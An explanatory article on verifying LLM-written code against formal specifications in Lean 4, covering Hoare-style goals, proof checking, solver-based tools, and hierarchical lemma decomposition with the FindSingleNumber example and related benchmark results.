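# Hierarchical proof search for verifying LLM-generated code against formal specifications

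## Programs, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Hierarchical proof search is an automatic method for proving that a program meets its formal specification, a precise logical statement of what the program must do. It splits a hard theorem about the program into simpler theorems, called lemmas, checks that the lemmas together imply the original, and then proves them one at a time. The finished proof covers every permitted input, and a machine can check each of its steps. The method belongs to formal verification, a field several decades old. High cost has largely confined formal verification to safety-critical software, as *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

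Large language models now write a great deal of software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the updated prospectus of 2 November, which Europa Press quoted in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). These figures do not measure how much of the code is correct.

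A language model writes a program by generating likely text one token at a time, without checking the result against a specification of what the program must do. The code may work nearly every time, but nothing guarantees that it is correct, so somebody has to review it. Ye and colleagues expect this review to become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows.

### The limits of testing

Programmers mostly judge code by testing it. They choose some inputs, run the program and compare its outputs with the answers they expect. Testing catches many errors but covers only the chosen inputs.

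A small task called FindSingleNumber shows how an error can slip through. It is the running example in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a proof-search system from ETH Zürich and Princeton. The input is a list of whole numbers in which one number occurs exactly once and every other number occurs exactly twice. The program must return the number that occurs once. For the list [2, 1, 3, 2, 3], an example from the project's web page, the answer is 1.

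Suppose a model proposes a shortcut that scans the list from the left and returns the first number that does not appear again later. On [2, 1, 3, 2, 3] the program skips the first 2, because another 2 follows, and correctly returns 1. It is also right on [7], [1, 2, 2] and [4, 1, 4]. But on [2, 2, 1] it skips the first 2, finds no 2 after the second, and wrongly returns 2. The program fails whenever both copies of some number come before the single one. A careful tester would probably think of that case, but the corresponding case in a longer program may be much harder to think of. No finite set of tests can cover every valid input, since a list can have any length and its numbers any size.

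Tests can also reject good code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which model developers long used as a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem pairs the description of a software fault with tests that a repair must pass. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reporting scores on the set because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and because of problems with the tests. At least six experienced software engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

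In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct repairs. For example, one test for the code-analysis tool pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description does not mention. A repair that does the same work under another name fails with an import error before the tests check its behaviour. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One problem from the algebra package sympy describes a single fault, but its tests cover two others as well. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model repeatedly failed them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole set. The audit still found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, even though an earlier expert review had tried to remove such faults.

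### The form of the verification goal

A test suite stands in for a requirement by listing examples of it. Formal verification begins by writing down the requirement itself, in logic. The requirement has two parts. The *precondition* P is a statement about the input x, and it marks out the inputs for which the program has to work. The *postcondition* Q is a statement about the input and the output together, and it fixes what counts as a right answer. With C for the program and C(x) for its output on x, the theorem to prove is

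∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x)).

In words, for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, the output of C on x satisfies the postcondition Q. This theorem is the *verification goal*. Computer scientists also write it as {P} C {Q} and call it a Hoare triple, after Tony Hoare, who introduced an earlier form of the notation in 1969. Because the goal is an implication, it holds for any input that violates P, whatever the program returns, so a proof gives no assurance about such inputs.

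Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a system in which people or programs write definitions, theorems and proofs that a machine checks. For FindSingleNumber, P and Q look as follows in Lean 4, with names shortened from the original.

```lean
def precond (nums : List Int) : Prop :=
  let counts := nums.map (fun x => nums.count x)
  counts.all (fun c => c = 1 ∨ c = 2) ∧ counts.count 1 = 1

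def postcond (nums : List Int) (result : Int) : Prop :=
  nums.length > 0
  ∧ (filterlist result nums).length = 1
  ∧ ∀ y ∈ nums, y = result ∨ (filterlist y nums).length = 2
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of logical statements, ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The precondition replaces each number in the list with the number of times it occurs, then requires every count to be 1 or 2 and exactly one count to be 1. The helper function `filterlist y nums` keeps only the elements equal to y, so the length of the list it returns is the number of times y occurs. The postcondition therefore requires the list to be non-empty, the result to occur once, and every other number in the list to occur twice.

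The program itself is short:

```lean
def FindSingleNumber (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) : Int :=
  match nums.filter (fun y => (filterlist y nums).length == 1) with
  | first :: _ => first
  | [] => 0
```

The function keeps the elements that occur once and returns the first of them, or 0 if there are none. The argument `h` is a proof that the list satisfies the precondition, so callers in Lean must supply this proof.

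On [2, 1, 3, 2, 3] the counts are [2, 1, 2, 2, 2]. All are 1 or 2, and exactly one is 1, so the precondition holds. The filter leaves [1], and the program returns 1. The list is not empty, 1 occurs once, and 2 and 3 each occur twice, so the postcondition also holds. For [2, 2, 3, 3] the counts are all 2, so the precondition fails and the verification goal is true, even though the program's last line would give 0, which is not in the list.

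That last line hints at where the work of a proof lies. Anyone who wants to prove the program correct has to show that it never reaches the 0 when the precondition holds, and so has to derive, from a statement about a list of counts, that some element of the original list occurs once. Running the program on one example involves no such argument. The theorem does:

```lean
theorem FindSingleNumber_spec (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) :
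    postcond nums (FindSingleNumber nums h) := by
  sorry
```

The part before `:= by` is the verification goal in Lean's notation, with `nums` in place of x, and the proof goes after `:= by`. `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but lets the rest of the file use the theorem, even though it is still unproved, so an author can check the outline of an argument before filling in the parts.

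Replacing the program with the faulty shortcut from the previous section would give a theorem of the same form. That theorem is false, since the input [2, 2, 1] satisfies the precondition and its output, 2, violates the postcondition. No search can prove it, although a search may well find the counterexample.

### How Lean checks a proof

Humans and machines usually write Lean proofs by working backwards from the goal. At any point, Lean can display the *goal state*, which consists of the facts available so far and the statement that remains to be proved. Each step is a *tactic*, a command that transforms this state. Lean runs the tactic and either reports an error or displays the new state, which may contain one goal, several or none. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

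The beginning of the proof that Goedel-Code-Prover found for FindSingleNumber makes a good illustration, because its first part is easy. The postcondition joins three statements with "and". The tactic `constructor` splits the goal in two, with the first statement on one side and the other two on the other. The first of the new goals is

```
nums : List Int
h : precond nums
⊢ nums.length > 0
```

The symbol ⊢ separates the available facts from the target. The proof goes on by contradiction. The tactic `by_contra` adds the opposite of the target to the facts and makes falsehood the new target:

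```
nums : List Int
h : precond nums
h0 : ¬ nums.length > 0
⊢ False
```

A list whose length is not greater than 0 is empty, so the next steps establish `nums = []` and put the empty list in place of `nums` everywhere. The fact `h` now states that the empty list satisfies the precondition. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies formulas by known equations, works this out: an empty list has no counts, so the number of counts equal to 1 is 0, and `h` has turned into the claim that 0 equals 1. From a false assumption anything follows, and the goal closes. Lean then displays the second goal, which is where the real difficulty sits. The whole proof that Li and colleagues print runs to over 130 lines and uses six lemmas, for a program of a few lines. (That proof concerns an equivalent version of the program, which scans the list recursively.)

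When a tactic fails, Lean reports a specific error, such as an expression with the wrong type or an unsolved goal, and shows the facts and the target at that point. A language model can take this report as input and revise the proof. Li and colleagues compare this cycle of editing, compiling and fixing to the way people work, and their system repeats it until the proof passes or a budget runs out.

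Lean's guarantee does not depend on its tactics, which can be elaborate programs and could have bugs. As the tactics run, they build a *proof term*, a formal object that records the complete derivation. Lean then passes the finished term to its *kernel*, a small program that checks that each step follows the rules of Lean's logic. A faulty tactic or a model's mistake can waste time and produce a term that the kernel rejects. Lean would accept a false theorem only if there were an error in the kernel, in the axioms the proof assumes, or in the system that surrounds the check.

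Checking proofs with a kernel suits language models particularly well. A person who reads a model's informal argument has to judge every step and may be fooled by a fluent mistake. A kernel applies the same checks wherever a proof came from, so the model can guess, borrow or try a thousand variants, and one accepted proof is enough to establish the theorem.

### Leaving the proof to a solver

Lean is an *interactive* prover, which means that a person or program has to supply the proof steps. Other tools are designed to spare users this work. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, rely on *SMT solvers*. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula about things like integers and arrays can be true. The programmer annotates the code. The verifier turns the code and annotations into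 formulas called *verification conditions*, whose truth guarantees that the code meets its specification, and passes them to the solver. For each condition, the solver looks for a way to make its negation true. If none exists, the condition holds.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a textbook example, a Dafny program that finds the largest number m in an array. The precondition is that the array has at least one element. The postconditions are that m is an element of the array and that no element is larger than m. The program sets m to the first element, then steps through the rest and updates m whenever it finds a larger element. Because the number of steps depends on the array, the programmer has to add a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and after each pass through it. Here the invariant is that m is the largest of the elements examined so far.

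Dafny derives three main conditions from this. The invariant must hold at the start, when the program has read one element. If it holds before a pass, it must hold afterward. When the loop reaches the end of the array, the invariant must imply the postconditions. Together these conditions amount to a proof by induction on the number of passes. Dafny verifies the program automatically, and the programmer writes no proof beyond the invariant.

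A Lean author would have to state and carry out the induction, though perhaps in a few lines, since Lean has its own automation. The tactic `omega` proves linear arithmetic goals, and `grind` can be tried on a wider range. Even so, the solver's help is substantial. Li and colleagues cite results on a set of algorithms with matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, where a frontier model without hierarchical search succeeded far more often in Dafny than in Lean.

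The difference matters when the automation fails. A solver may find a supposed counterexample or run out of time, and Li and colleagues argue that this gives a model little useful feedback. Dafny identifies the annotation it could not establish but does not show a partial proof with the remaining goal. This leaves it unclear whether the program is wrong, the invariant is too weak, or the solver merely needs an intermediate assertion. Ye and colleagues make the same complaint and add that solver-based proofs can be brittle. Both groups built their work on Lean and are defending their own choice of tool. Still, their point about feedback is sound for a search procedure, which needs information about how far each attempt has progressed and what is left to prove.

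Lean has two further advantages. Dafny and Verus normally rely on a large solver and on the translation from code to formulas when they accept a program, whereas Lean relies on a small kernel to check proofs. Lean's logic is also more expressive than the first-order formulas that SMT solvers handle best, and its mathematical library, Mathlib, has many theorems that a proof can use. These advantages may not outweigh the convenience of a solver for everyday verification of systems code, where Li and colleagues call the solver-based tools highly effective.

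### Writing the specification, the code and the proof

Producing verified code requires writing a specification, writing a program, and proving that the program meets the specification. These three tasks can have different authors and fail in different ways, but discussions of "verified AI code" tend to conflate them.

Ye and colleagues designed their benchmark, VERINA, so that researchers can test the tasks separately or together. Each of its 189 Lean programming problems has an English description, a reference program, a specification and a set of tests, and researchers can ask a model to supply one or more missing pieces. One simple problem is to remove the element at position k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's size. The postcondition requires that the result be one element shorter, that the elements before position k stay the same, and that those after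 it move one place to the left. Without the last requirement, a program that filled the result with zeros from position k onward would satisfy the specification.

The benchmark includes negative tests to catch such omissions. These are wrong outputs that the specification must exclude. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, counting from zero, the correct result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The output [1, 2, 4] breaks the first clause, [2, 2, 4, 5] the second and [1, 2, 4, 4] the third. Tests therefore remain useful in formal verification as a check on the specification. The kernel cannot check whether a specification states the intended requirement, so a valid proof may establish the wrong one.

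Which of the three tasks is hardest depends on the tools. Sun and colleagues, who worked with textbook programs in Dafny, thought a solver could often provide the proof, and said the specification appeared to be the "showstopper" for verifying generated code. Li and colleagues' system instead receives P, C and Q already written in Lean and has to find the proof that replaces `sorry`. Turning an informal request into P and Q is outside its scope. The specifications came from VERINA and two other benchmarks. VERINA also supplied the programs for 189 of the 427 test problems. GPT-5.2 wrote the other 238, and the researchers checked them by hand.

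## Why a single attempt often fails to prove a program correct

The most direct way to replace `sorry` is *whole-proof generation*, in which a language model writes the complete proof in one output and the proof assistant checks it. This works on many short theorems and takes little compute to repeat, but it often fails on theorems about programs, even when the model's plan is correct.

### Eight correct plans and no proof

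*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such failure, on a lemma called `max_deg_remove_node`. The lemma comes from a project to verify a graph-colouring algorithm in Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant similar to Lean. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and the degree of a node is the number of its edges. Suppose v and x are different nodes with no edge between them, and both have degree n, the highest in the graph. The lemma states that the highest degree is still n after x is removed.

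An informal proof takes two sentences. Removing a node adds no edges, so no degree can rise above n. The node v had no edge to x, so v still has degree n.

The human-written Rocq proof uses more than 25 tactics. It has to work through the project's own definitions of degree, maximum degree, adjacency and node removal, and derive from them facts that the informal proof assumes.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a complete proof eight times, and Rocq rejected all eight attempts. Every attempt followed the plan of the human proof, which shows that the new maximum is at most n and at least n, and therefore equals n. But each relied on two to five lemmas that did not exist, such as `max_deg_non_increasing`. Where a part of the proof grew too long, the model left a gap or wrote `Admitted`, Rocq's counterpart of `sorry`. Seven attempts also contained a type error because ≤, as they used it,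 refers in this project to a type of positive integers instead of the natural numbers.

The automatic prover CoqHammer also failed to prove `max_deg_remove_node`. It selects existing lemmas that look relevant to a goal, translates the lemmas and the goal into first-order logic, and sends them to external solvers. If a solver finds a proof, CoqHammer rebuilds it in a form that Rocq can check. This works well when a goal follows from a combination of known facts, but `max_deg_remove_node` needs a case split and several intermediate steps.

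Both tools can prove easier theorems. Of 100 theorems from the same project, GPT-5.2 proved 31 in a single pass and CoqHammer proved 22. Quarry, Zhang and colleagues' system, proved `max_deg_remove_node` after splitting it into smaller lemmas.

### The cost of ten missing lemmas

Zhang and colleagues estimate that carrying out GPT-5.2's plan takes about ten auxiliary lemmas and 176 lines of Rocq. One of these lemmas is that the highest degree in a graph is at least the degree of any given node. Even this seemingly obvious fact needs a proof in Rocq, because it is a claim about how a particular function computes the maximum of a list, and Quarry's proof of it uses two more lemmas. In a one-pass answer, the model has to state all of these lemmas so that they fit together, and prove each one, before Rocq has checked any of it.

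If a model proves each of ten lemmas correctly half the time, and its successes are independent, it will get all ten right in a single output about once in 1,024 attempts. If it can instead submit the lemmas separately, keep those that pass and retry the others, it needs an average of two attempts per lemma, or about 20 in all.

Real errors are not independent, as the seven identical mistakes about ≤ show. A single error message from Rocq would have exposed those mistakes, and the model might have fixed them on its next try. The eight failures therefore reflect a lack of feedback as well as the length of the proof. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, attributes agents' lead over whole-proof provers largely to the agents' access to compiler feedback. It adds that the whole-proof provers had only one attempt and might improve substantially if they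 could revise their answers.

Sometimes the missing lemma already exists in the library, and a search can find it. Many Lean proofs are short once the model has the right fact, but the theorem's statement may not indicate what that fact is, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out. No search would have found `max_deg_non_increasing`, because nobody had written it, so the model had to prove the lemma itself.

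### Sampling more proofs

Since checking is cheap, one could simply ask for many more proofs. If a model proves a given theorem with probability p per attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of proving a theorem, at least one of 128 attempts succeeds about 72% of the time. If the chance is one in 100,000, even 1,024 attempts produce a proof only about 1% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore proves the theorems that the model already had a fair chance of proving, after which more attempts add little.

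Li and colleagues saw this when they drew up to 1,024 samples per task from BFS-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2, two specialised provers with 32 billion parameters each. Both provers' success rates levelled off well before 1,024 samples on all three benchmarks. With 128 attempts per task, BFS-Prover-V2 had the highest overall success rate of the specialised provers, at 23.8%.

Li and colleagues' evidence does not quite fit their description of the plateau as a limit of whole-proof generation, because one of the provers, BFS-Prover-V2, searches for a proof one tactic at a time. The curves could also have flattened because the provers were developed for mathematics and were unfamiliar with code. Comparing both methods on the same model is more informative. Without further training, GPT-OSS-120B, a general open model, proved 20.1% of the VERINA tasks with whole proofs and 44.9% with hierarchical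 search. The gain does not come only from splitting proofs into parts, because the search also let the model revise its proofs in response to Lean's error messages.

### Searching one tactic at a time

Step-by-step search is older than whole-proof generation by large models. It checks each tactic as soon as the model proposes it, so an early error cannot invalidate later lines. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the standard version, which goes back to OpenAI's GPT-f prover of 2020.

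The search builds a tree of proof states with the theorem at the root. Each edge is a tactic that leads from one state to the next. In each round, the search picks an unexplored node, samples several possible tactics from the model and runs them in the proof assistant. It discards tactics that produce errors and adds new nodes for the rest. The search stops when it reaches a state with no goals left or runs out of budget.

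GPT-f used *best-first search*, which always picks the node with the highest score. A node's score is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the tactics on the path from the root. For example, a path of two tactics with probability 0.5 each has a combined probability of 0.25, so the search will try a single untried tactic with probability 0.3 first. Adding a tactic can never raise a path's score, so the method is biased towards short proofs.

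*Monte Carlo tree search*, which became famous through game-playing programs, also learns from what happened further down the tree. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, adapted it to proofs. Their system uses a policy model, which proposes tactics, and a critic model, which estimates the chance that a goal is provable. It repeats three steps:

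1. Selection. Starting at the theorem, the program follows the most promising tactics down to goals that it has not yet explored.
2. Expansion. The policy model proposes tactics for those goals, and the proof assistant runs them.
3. Back-propagation. The program passes the estimated values of the explored goals back up to the theorem and updates the record of every tactic on the way.

Proving by induction on k that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k requires proving both the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. If the critic estimates the chances of proving these goals at 0.9 and 0.5, and we assume for simplicity that the two chances are independent, the induction tactic gets the value 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When the search program next selects a tactic, it weighs each tactic's average value against the policy model's initial rating, and the average counts for more the more often the program has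 tried that tactic.

Proofs are harder to search than board games. A chess program chooses from a short list of legal moves and can concentrate on the opponent's most likely replies. A prover can choose from an unlimited number of tactics, and it has to prove every goal that remains after applying one. A poor tactic may also turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, and the search can waste much of its budget trying to prove it.

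The more basic problem is that the search tree grows exponentially with the length of the proof. In Zhang and colleagues' simplified model, the prover has b options at each of L steps, so there are b^L possible paths. With only two options per step, a 25-step proof has about 33.6 million paths. A good model avoids nearly all of them, but a longer proof gives it more chances to choose a wrong step. If the same proof can be split into five independent lemmas of five steps each, the count drops to 5 × 2^5 = 160.

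That calculation assumes the five lemmas are already known. Induction and case analysis derive new goals from the form of the current one, but they do not produce separate facts, such as the lemma about the highest degree in a graph. The prover has to propose such a fact before the search can use it.

### Mathematics and code

Specialised provers had done far better in mathematics. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) collected results for both mathematics and code. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 92.6% of miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, but no specialised prover in Li and colleagues' comparison exceeded 25.5% on any of the three code benchmarks. Li and colleagues give three reasons for the gap, and later work with general models makes it possible to test them.

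**Little text explains how to prove programs correct.** Models learn how to plan a proof from textbooks, competition solutions and online discussions that explain mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Li and colleagues argue that almost no comparable text exists for program specifications, so models propose lemmas that are false or no easier than the original goal. GPT-5.2's eight sound plans are some evidence against this claim, although graphs are a familiar topic in mathematics. Li and colleagues' own experiment is stronger evidence. The success rate on VERINA rose from 19.6% to 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro proposed the lemmas and Gemini-3-Flash proved them, and was 58.2% when their specially trained model proposed the lemmas. A general model could thus plan these proofs nearly as well as one trained for the purpose, so the scarcity of text probably explains less than Li and colleagues suggest.

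**Each program brings new definitions.** A proof about real numbers can draw on thousands of lemmas in Mathlib. No library has lemmas about `filterlist`, the helper function in FindSingleNumber, so the proof first has to establish that the length of its output equals Lean's built-in count. This reason has held up best. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested provers on 500 proof tasks from open-source Lean software verification projects. Provers tuned for mathematics transferred poorly, and tasks were less likely to be solved when their proofs depended, directly or indirectly, on many of the project's own definitions and lemmas. Showing the models only the relevant parts of the project helped, but left many tasks unsolved.

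The strongest general models can now handle such projects, at least under favourable conditions. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. In a later experiment, OpenAI's Astra extended the Lean version with path splitting, loop unrolling and instruction scheduling, and completed the compiler's proofs. The best versions by DeepSeek and Kimi models added no new verified compiler pass. CompCert already has many lemmas about its own definitions, which a newly written program does not have.

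**Code needs different tactics.** Proofs in mathematics often use tactics such as `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities. Proofs about programs deal with lists, trees and machine integers, and need induction, case splits and general automation such as `grind`. A prover trained on mathematics may keep choosing unsuitable tactics. For a general model, this looks like the easiest of the three problems to fix. Li and colleagues' prompt lists recommended tactics, with `grind` first. Ganguly and colleagues' EasyProver tries several tactics in parallel and returns one that works. Neither group measured how much these aids contribute.

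*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) suggests that the way a model is used can matter more than any of the three differences. Yao gave GPT-5.4 a set of 423 Lean tasks, each requiring a program and a proof that it met a given specification. With reasoning switched off and five attempts per task, the model solved 24.6%, even though it saw Lean's errors after each failure. Yao then turned reasoning on, kept all earlier attempts in the conversation and let the model search Mathlib. With these changes, it solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten model calls and 95.0% within 50. More frequent checking does not explain the rise from 24.6% to 60.3%, because the model submitted fewer than five proofs per task on average in those ten calls.

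Yao changed three things at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. The result also depended on the model; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached only 24.6% after 50 calls. EasyProver used a general model without further training and either proved or refuted all 189 VERINA tasks and all 77 in AlgoVeri, a benchmark of classical algorithms. Ganguly and colleagues did not test the same model without their search system, so the results do not show how much the search system contributed.

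### How decomposition entered machine proving

Researchers developed decomposition mainly for mathematics. HyperTree Proof Search treated the goals left by a tactic as separate problems, so it could split a theorem only where a tactic did. On a held-out set of theorems in Metamath, a very simple proof language, it proved 65.4%, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f, and 82.6% once the model also learned from its own searches on those theorems.

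Later in 2022, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (*Draft, Sketch, and Prove*) had a language model choose the intermediate statements. The model turns an informal proof, written by a person or a model, into a formal sketch that states the main steps but leaves their proofs blank. An automatic prover then tries to fill in the blanks. For example, the informal proof of 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 completes the square. The sketch lists the resulting equations and inequalities as separate steps, each far easier for the prover than the original problem.

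On the miniF2F test problems, this raised the automatic prover's success rate from 20.9% to 39.3% with human-written informal proofs and to 38.9% with generated ones. When Jiang and colleagues left out the informal proofs, the rate fell only to 34.0%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the method ineffective for program verification because it seems to rely on informal proofs, which programs rarely have.

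*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024) applied tree search to writing verified programs in Dafny and Coq. The system adds a few lines at a time and runs the verifier on the unfinished program. If the verifier finds an error that no continuation could repair, the system discards the new lines. If the program passes so far, the system adds the lines to the tree. If the verifier cannot yet give a result, the model writes more. A program that has passed so far may still have no correct completion, so its score may be too high.

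With a budget of 5,000 generated tokens each, the system's average success rate on 15 small problems was about 30 percentage points higher than that of sampling whole programs. The equal budgets make this a fairer comparison than most in the field. Another baseline, which gave the model the verifier's error messages after each failed attempt, did worse than plain sampling, possibly because the model, a 34-billion-parameter code model from 2023, could not use the messages.

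VerMCTS split the writing of a program into small steps but did not look for lemmas that would make a proof easier. ProD-RL, also from 2024, trained a prover for the proof assistant Isabelle to look for such lemmas. According to Li and colleagues, the prover earned rewards for proposing and proving lemmas that were both correct and new. In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 applied reinforcement learning to splitting mathematical theorems into subgoals, but it still wrote whole proofs when Li and colleagues tested it on code.

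More recent systems check a proposed split before they try to prove its parts. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, the final step from the intermediate statements to the theorem was one of the gaps left for the prover, so the prover could complete every other step and still fail at the end. In *Turing Agent* (2026), a system for formalising research mathematics, an agent must first prove in Lean that the proposed claims, taken as assumptions, imply the theorem. Other agents start on the claims only after that proof succeeds.

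## Splitting a correctness theorem into lemmas and checking the split

Goedel-Code-Prover also checks a proposed split before it tries to prove the parts. The language model receives the complete Lean file and the name of the theorem to prove. It first explains its strategy in ordinary language. Then it writes the lemmas, with `sorry` in place of their proofs, and a complete proof of the theorem that uses them. For FindSingleNumber, the output could look like this, with names shortened from the proof that Li and colleagues published:

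```lean
lemma filter_count (x : Int) (nums : List Int) :
    (filterlist x nums).length = nums.count x := by
  sorry

lemma result_once (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) :
    nums.count (FindSingleNumber nums h) = 1 := by
  sorry

lemma others_twice (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) (r x : Int)
    (hx : x ∈ nums) (hr : nums.count r = 1) (hne : x ≠ r) :
    nums.count x = 2 := by
  sorry

theorem FindSingleNumber_spec (nums : List Int) (h : precond nums) :
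    postcond nums (FindSingleNumber nums h) := by
  -- here the model writes a complete proof that uses all three lemmas
```

Each lemma is now a theorem in its own right, and the model can split it again in the same way.

The prompt suggests four strategies for finding lemmas:

- Follow the structure of the goal. A goal of the form "P and Q" becomes two lemmas. For "P or Q" it is enough to prove one side, and for "some x has property P" the model looks for such an x.
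- Use induction. For a claim about lists, one lemma covers the empty list, and another shows that the claim survives when an element joins the front of a list.
- Rewrite in steps. To prove A = D, the model proves A = B, B = C and C = D. The length of `filterlist x nums`, for example, equals the length of the list that Lean's own filter function returns, which in turn equals Lean's count of x.
- Split into cases. Each branch of an if-then-else gets its own lemma.

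*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a system that splits a goal only after a direct proof has failed, which avoids needless lemmas on easy goals. Goedel-Code-Prover splits goals without first trying a direct proof.

### The six lemmas behind FindSingleNumber

The published proof covers the recursive version of the program, which scans the list from the left and returns the first number that `filterlist` finds exactly once in the whole list.

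| Lemma | What it states | Lemmas used in its proof |
|---|---|---|
| `filter_count` | For any x, `filterlist` keeps as many elements as the list has copies of x. | none |
| `single_exists` | If the precondition holds, some number in the list occurs once. | none |
| `scan_finds_single` | If the part of the list still to scan contains a number that occurs once in the whole list, the scan returns such a number. | none |
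| `result_once` | If the precondition holds, the program's result occurs once. | `filter_count`, `single_exists`, `scan_finds_single` |
| `single_unique` | If the precondition holds, any two numbers in the list that each occur once are equal. | none |
| `others_twice` | If the precondition holds and r occurs once, every other number in the list occurs twice. | `single_unique` |

The proof tree on Li and colleagues' project page has two rounds of decomposition. The first produced the lemmas `result_once` and `others_twice`, and the second produced the other four.

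To prove `result_once`, the model takes the number u that `single_exists` provides. `filter_count` turns the fact that u occurs once into a fact about `filterlist`, the function the program uses. `scan_finds_single` then shows that the program's result has the same property, and `filter_count` turns that property back into a count.

`scan_finds_single` covers the part of the list still to be scanned because its proof is by induction on that part. If the next number occurs once in the whole list, the scan returns it. Otherwise u must come later, and the induction hypothesis gives the claim for the shorter remainder. If the lemma covered only a scan of the complete list, the induction hypothesis would not apply to that remainder.

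`single_unique` has the longest proof of the six. Suppose that a and b are different and that each occurs once. Deleting every number that occurs twice leaves at least these two elements. But a short induction shows that the number of remaining elements is the number of counts equal to 1, and the precondition allows only one such count, so a and b must be equal. `others_twice` follows quickly. The precondition allows only counts of 1 and 2, and if x occurred once, `single_unique` would imply that x equals r.

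The main theorem has three parts. For the first, the precondition rules out an empty list. For the second, `result_once` shows that the result occurs once. For the third, `others_twice`, with r set to the program's result, shows that every other number in the list occurs twice. The last two parts also use `filter_count` to convert the counts into the lengths in the postcondition.

The four strategies account for only some of these lemmas. `single_unique` mentions neither the program nor `filterlist`, and it does not follow from the form of the theorem, so the model had to come up with it. Cobblestone, an earlier system for Rocq, keeps the working parts of a failed proof and retries the subproblems that tactics have left open. Zhang and colleagues see its failure to invent lemmas like `single_unique` as a weakness. Their system, Quarry, lets the model choose its lemmas freely. Quarry's proof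 of `max_deg_remove_node` introduces four lemmas in the first split. The finished proof tree has 12 nodes, and each leaf involves only one or two of the project's definitions.

### Checking that the lemmas are enough

Lean checks the split by compiling the file. Because `sorry` lets Lean use the lemmas as if they had proofs, a successful compilation establishes that

(L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₖ) → G,

where L₁ to Lₖ are the lemmas and G is the goal. Li and colleagues call this check *proof reconstruction*. They also require the proof of G to use every lemma, so that the model cannot pad its answer with irrelevant ones. Quarry makes a similar check in Rocq, with the lemmas temporarily admitted.

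Proof reconstruction does not show that the lemmas are true. Suppose the model replaced `single_exists` with an invented lemma that has a simpler condition:

```lean
lemma nonempty_has_single (nums : List Int) (h : nums.length > 0) :
    ∃ x ∈ nums, nums.count x = 1 := by
  sorry
```

This lemma states that every non-empty list contains a number that occurs exactly once. The proof of `result_once` barely changes. The precondition rules out the empty list, so the new lemma applies and provides the number u. Lean accepts the reconstruction. But the lemma is false for [1, 1], so no search can prove it, and the system could waste its whole budget trying.

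Li and colleagues give a more extreme example, a lemma stating that a list is empty and has length greater than zero. Anything follows from a contradiction, so this lemma would yield a valid reconstruction of any theorem. A less obvious error is to drop a condition the lemma needs. This makes the lemma shorter and easier to apply, and Goedel-Code-Prover's decomposition score favours simpler lemmas, so the system needs a separate check for false ones.

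### Testing whether the lemmas are true

Li and colleagues check the lemmas by *counterexample search*. They wrote a Lean tactic called `quickcheck`, which extends the Lean library Plausible and tests each lemma on random inputs. Plausible generates values for the variables and checks the lemma's hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, it discards the sample and tries another. If the hypotheses hold but the conclusion is false, it has found a counterexample, which it tries to simplify.

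Plausible's documentation illustrates random sampling with ten lists of integers. The second, [1, 1], would refute `nonempty_has_single`. When `quickcheck` refutes any lemma, Goedel-Code-Prover discards the whole decomposition, even if the other lemmas are true.

A counterexample settles the question, but a lemma that passes may still be false. `quickcheck` tries at most 1,000 inputs. If a lemma is false on a fraction q of the inputs that the sampler produces, and the samples are independent, the chance that n trials all miss the error is

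(1 − q)^n.

With 1,000 trials per check, a lemma that is false on 1 input in 100 goes undetected about once in 23,000 checks. The miss rate rises to about 37% for a lemma that is false on 1 input in 1,000, and to about 90% for one that is false on 1 input in 10,000. Reducing that 90% to 5% would take about 30,000 trials per check.

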